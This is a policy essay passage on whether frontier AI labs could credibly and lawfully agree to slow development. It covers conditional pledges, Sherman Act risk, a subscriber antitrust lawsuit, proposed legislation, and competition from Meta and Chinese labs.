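A leader can promise to slow down on a condition he knows nobody will meet, and so get credit for caution without changing anything. In the four-lab example, a leader who is certain another lab will refuse can sign the all-four pledge without having to slow down, even if he would hate to do so. Observers can therefore learn very little from his signature about what he wants.

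The more parties a promise requires to join, the less likely the lab is to have to keep it. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, a lab that needs three others to join has a 51% chance of having to slow down. A lab that needs nine others has a 13% chance. Requiring every Chinese developer to join, or proof that no evaluator can yet provide, may bring the chance close to zero. Some leaders may set these conditions because they believe a smaller agreement would be useless. Readers can't tell them from leaders who want an excuse by the wording alone.

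The steps a pledge requires before anyone else has signed are a better sign of whether a lab is serious. A serious lab can let evaluators measure its research computing now, pay its deposit and show that it could slow down within a month. These steps give rivals little advantage, and a lab that never expected to slow down would have little reason to take them. Anthropic's unconditional promise to admit evaluators is one such step.

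In a pledge that labs could meet, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI might each agree not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable models until 60 days after its training ends. The pledge would last six months from a stated date and bind once three of the four had signed, provided that their lawyers were satisfied it was legal. One evaluator would work inside every signatory and report each month only whether the lab had observed the 60-day wait. Any lab could leave with 30 days' notice, and removing the evaluator would count as leaving.

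Three signatures are enough here because a 60-day wait would set the labs back fairly little, so three labs could gain from it even if the fourth kept racing. A full pause would set them back much more and would probably need all four. The labs could also require Chinese developers to join before the pledge is renewed, rather than before it starts. The first slowdown would then be short enough to fit within America's lead, and the wait could grow longer if Chinese developers joined.

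The pledge also needs a deadline for signing. Without one, every leader can keep saying he is ready as soon as the others are. If the deadline passes with too few signatures, the organizer should publish the names of the labs that signed, so everyone can see which did not.

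## Would a joint slowdown be lawful, and what about developers outside it?

AI labs that agreed to slow down together might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the American antitrust law that forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The law allows each lab to decide independently to keep racing because the others are. Any agreement would also leave out some developers, who could keep going while the signatories waited.

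### When is a slowdown an agreement?

Rivals have an agreement in this sense if they commit to a common plan, even informally. When they do the same thing without such a commitment, lawyers call it parallel conduct, and it is lawful even if each company watches the others closely. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies that had all stayed out of one another's territory, because the complaint gave too little reason to think they had agreed to do so. A lab facing a conspiracy claim could therefore offer herding as a defense, arguing that it had copied its rivals for fear of standing out.

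Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that agreements to limit output are the standard example of a per se violation. A pause looks like such an agreement, because the labs would be promising not to develop or sell new products.

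A joint pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a lab's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, which federal officials cannot prevent.

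The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. The first three rows of the table follow Felstead's analysis of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other labs stop work on similar models.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still holds back the others |
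| The labs promise one another to pause | High, and a court might condemn it per se |
| A law requires all of them to pause | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

The features that make a pledge believable also make it easier to prove in court. For example, the named signatories, notice period and shared evaluator in the 60-day pledge sketched earlier would give a plaintiff most of the evidence needed.

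Labs could still slow down one after another without an agreement. OpenAI, for example, could adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait for its own reasons. But a company that publicly invites rivals to follow takes some legal risk even if they ignore the invitation. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted.

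### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, which would make a subscription worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and triple damages. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, triple damages would come to $720 million.

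The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.

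The plaintiffs also cite the lab leaders' own statements about antitrust law as evidence against the companies. Amodei had written that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which the plaintiffs say shows intent.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would have been unlikely to succeed, since the Supreme Court has long protected rivals that lobby the government together. The plaintiffs also do not claim in their complaint that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all"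 if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements.

The labs' best defense may be that they promised so little. The leaders' replies to Amodei were too vague to be of use to rivals, which also makes them weak evidence of an agreement. Lehane's remark is more awkward for OpenAI, though companies can work together on safety without limiting how fast they develop AI. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December.

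Even if the lawsuit fails, it could discourage a slowdown. Felstead notes that in June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. To make that statement useful to rivals, Anthropic would have to name them and give a date and a limit, and its lawyers now have a good reason to advise against all three.

### Who could give the labs permission?

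Amodei asked for government help with only some kinds of coordination. He wrote that officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't need to join the labs' talks. Altman replied that OpenAI could start giving people confidence in its safety work without an exemption or a new law.

They may both be right, because they seem to have had different activities in mind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways labs could cooperate, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing safety methods and pooling computing power. None of these requires a lab to sell less. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Amodei's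 second step, however, calls for a shared limit on progress, which is much harder to defend.

A federal agency could grant a waiver promising not to sue the labs, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. Congress could protect the labs from all of them. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a government-approved agreement. Medical suppliers cooperated under it during the pandemic, but they were trying to increase production, whereas the labs would be agreeing to slow down.

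The Trump administration has been hostile to giving AI companies an antitrust exemption so they can slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration likened to building barriers that keep competitors out. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

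Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption too, but many would like official guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published a selection of the answers without counting them. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought Congress would write a rule that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies could easily change their guidance. A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not put safety first.

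Guidance could arrive fairly soon. The Justice Department and the FTC are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead suggests that the new version could explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason. That would help the labs' lawyers but would not bind a judge.

### Safety pact or cartel?

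A joint slowdown could raise the labs' profits even if it made nobody safer. Suppose four labs each spend $40 billion a year developing new models, mainly to stop customers from moving to the other three. If all four cut that spending by a quarter, each would save $10 billion and none would lose customers to the others. Subscribers would pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. A lab that made the same cut alone would save the money but lose customers, so slowing down alone is better evidence of good faith than offering to slow down together.

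Critics of the exemption suspect this sort of motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. One of Amodei's own arguments for coordination is that it would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is a sensible way to persuade a reluctant competitor but also something a cartel's organizer would say.

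The case for coordination is that competition makes each lab spend too little on a danger that mostly threatens other people. Felstead adds that labs that test one another's models can find weaknesses the developer's own staff would miss, and that labs that share news of accidents can avoid repeating them. He does not want a general exemption, since he thinks courts are right to distrust agreements among competitors.

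We could learn more about a pact from its terms than from the labs' motives. A pact aimed at safety could limit the use of new models in AI research while leaving the labs free to compete on price and improve existing products. It would end on a fixed date unless an outside body found a reason to renew it. A pact that also covered prices, or made it harder for new companies to enter, would deserve much more suspicion.

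### What would a government order change?

If a law set the pace, the labs would no longer need to agree on one, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also help shield chief executives from blame, much as the IMF's request helped shield the bankers who lent more to Mexico.

Officials may then hesitate to order a slowdown for much the same reason that labs hesitate to begin one. If a Treasury secretary helped impose a slowdown and China took the lead, critics could single him out for blame. If he left the labs alone and one of them caused a disaster, he could share the blame with the lab and with every other official who had done nothing.

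The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary and does not solve either problem. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Neither step limits how fast a lab can develop AI. If the same companies also agreed to such a limit, the president's approval might not protect them from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, and said that tacit approval from federal officials gave them no immunity.

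Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law by early December.

| | Main power over pace |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | None in the steps due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
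| MONITOR Act | Must approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Can limit how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval for releases would not necessarily limit recursive self-improvement, because a lab waiting for approval to sell a model could still use it to build the next one unless the regulator stopped that too. The SAFE AI Act deals with growth directly, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about 23-fold before those measures took effect.

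Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

### Developers outside the agreement

An antitrust waiver would protect only the companies that wanted to join a pledge, while an American law would also bind any that refused. Meta is the obvious holdout. Mark Zuckerberg has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford and could hire researchers frustrated by a slowdown at other companies. If Meta were three months behind the signatories, they could pause for only three months before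 it caught up, no matter how far behind China was.

Chinese labs have fewer chips than American labs. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the US Senate that computing power was the only important resource in which China lagged meaningfully. Anthropic credits American export controls for part of that gap. Chhabra and Anthropic both have an interest in the controls, which hold back Anthropic's competitors, but the gap in chips is not seriously in dispute.

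Chinese labs could get around the controls by renting chips in other countries, but since 19 November the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. Smuggling would weaken the effect of these restrictions.

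Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, are harder still to include. Once a model is released, the developer cannot recall it, and an evaluator cannot monitor what thousands of strangers do with it. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Many American companies already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customize. A slowdown at the American labs would give more customers a reason to switch.

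### How long could the American labs slow down?

At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The current gap is uncertain, partly because the American labs have stronger models they have not released. The table shows how long the Chinese labs would take to catch up, assuming they would need seven months at their present speed to reach the Americans' current level.

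| Chinese labs' speed | If American labs pause | If American labs go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 7 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | 9 months | 28 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | Never |

With a four-month lead, the first row would fall to four and eight months. The last row shows roughly what would happen if every Chinese lab suffered as much from losing rented chips as Moonshot expects to, and if each release brought as much progress as before. This estimate is probably too optimistic from the American point of view, because the labs would look for other chips and for methods that need fewer of them.

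A slowdown in the United States might also slow the Chinese labs. Chhabra told the Senate that they use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They cannot distill a model that only its developer can use. They also learn from American research, and would have less to copy if there were less of it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not think the United States can pause at all. If China pulled ahead in AI, he said in September, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios). This is a reasonable objection to a several-year pause without China, but it does not rule out a slowdown shorter than America's lead. Bessent is also certain that China would refuse to pause, though nobody has tested that prediction with a verifiable offer.

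Amodei shares Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead but thinks the democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. He expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and thinks that even if those projects avoided an accident, they could let China dominate democracies militarily. The 60- to 90-day wait he wants the law to require would probably fit within the democracies' lead. By Eli Lifland's estimates, the wait would gain two to five months, which is less than a seven-month lead but could use up a four-month one.

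Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the American labs' lead gives them far too little time to make AI safe, so he favors an early pause and talks with China. If he is right that the work will take many years, the labs cannot finish it within their lead, even if antitrust law allows them to slow down together.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what it would lose by falling behind. A country with a slightly better model still needs factories, energy and trained soldiers to turn it into military power. He also cites a warning that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. A larger lead gives the labs more time to slow down but could also make China more afraid.

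If the American labs paused for seven months and the Chinese labs then caught up, the most capable system in the world would still be about seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. But the United States would have lost the option of slowing down later, when the models might be more dangerous. Amodei wants to use some of the lead now because he considers this the most treacherous stretch of AI development, and he wants to keep the export controls while negotiating with China. In his November essay, he notes that the White House has so far taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
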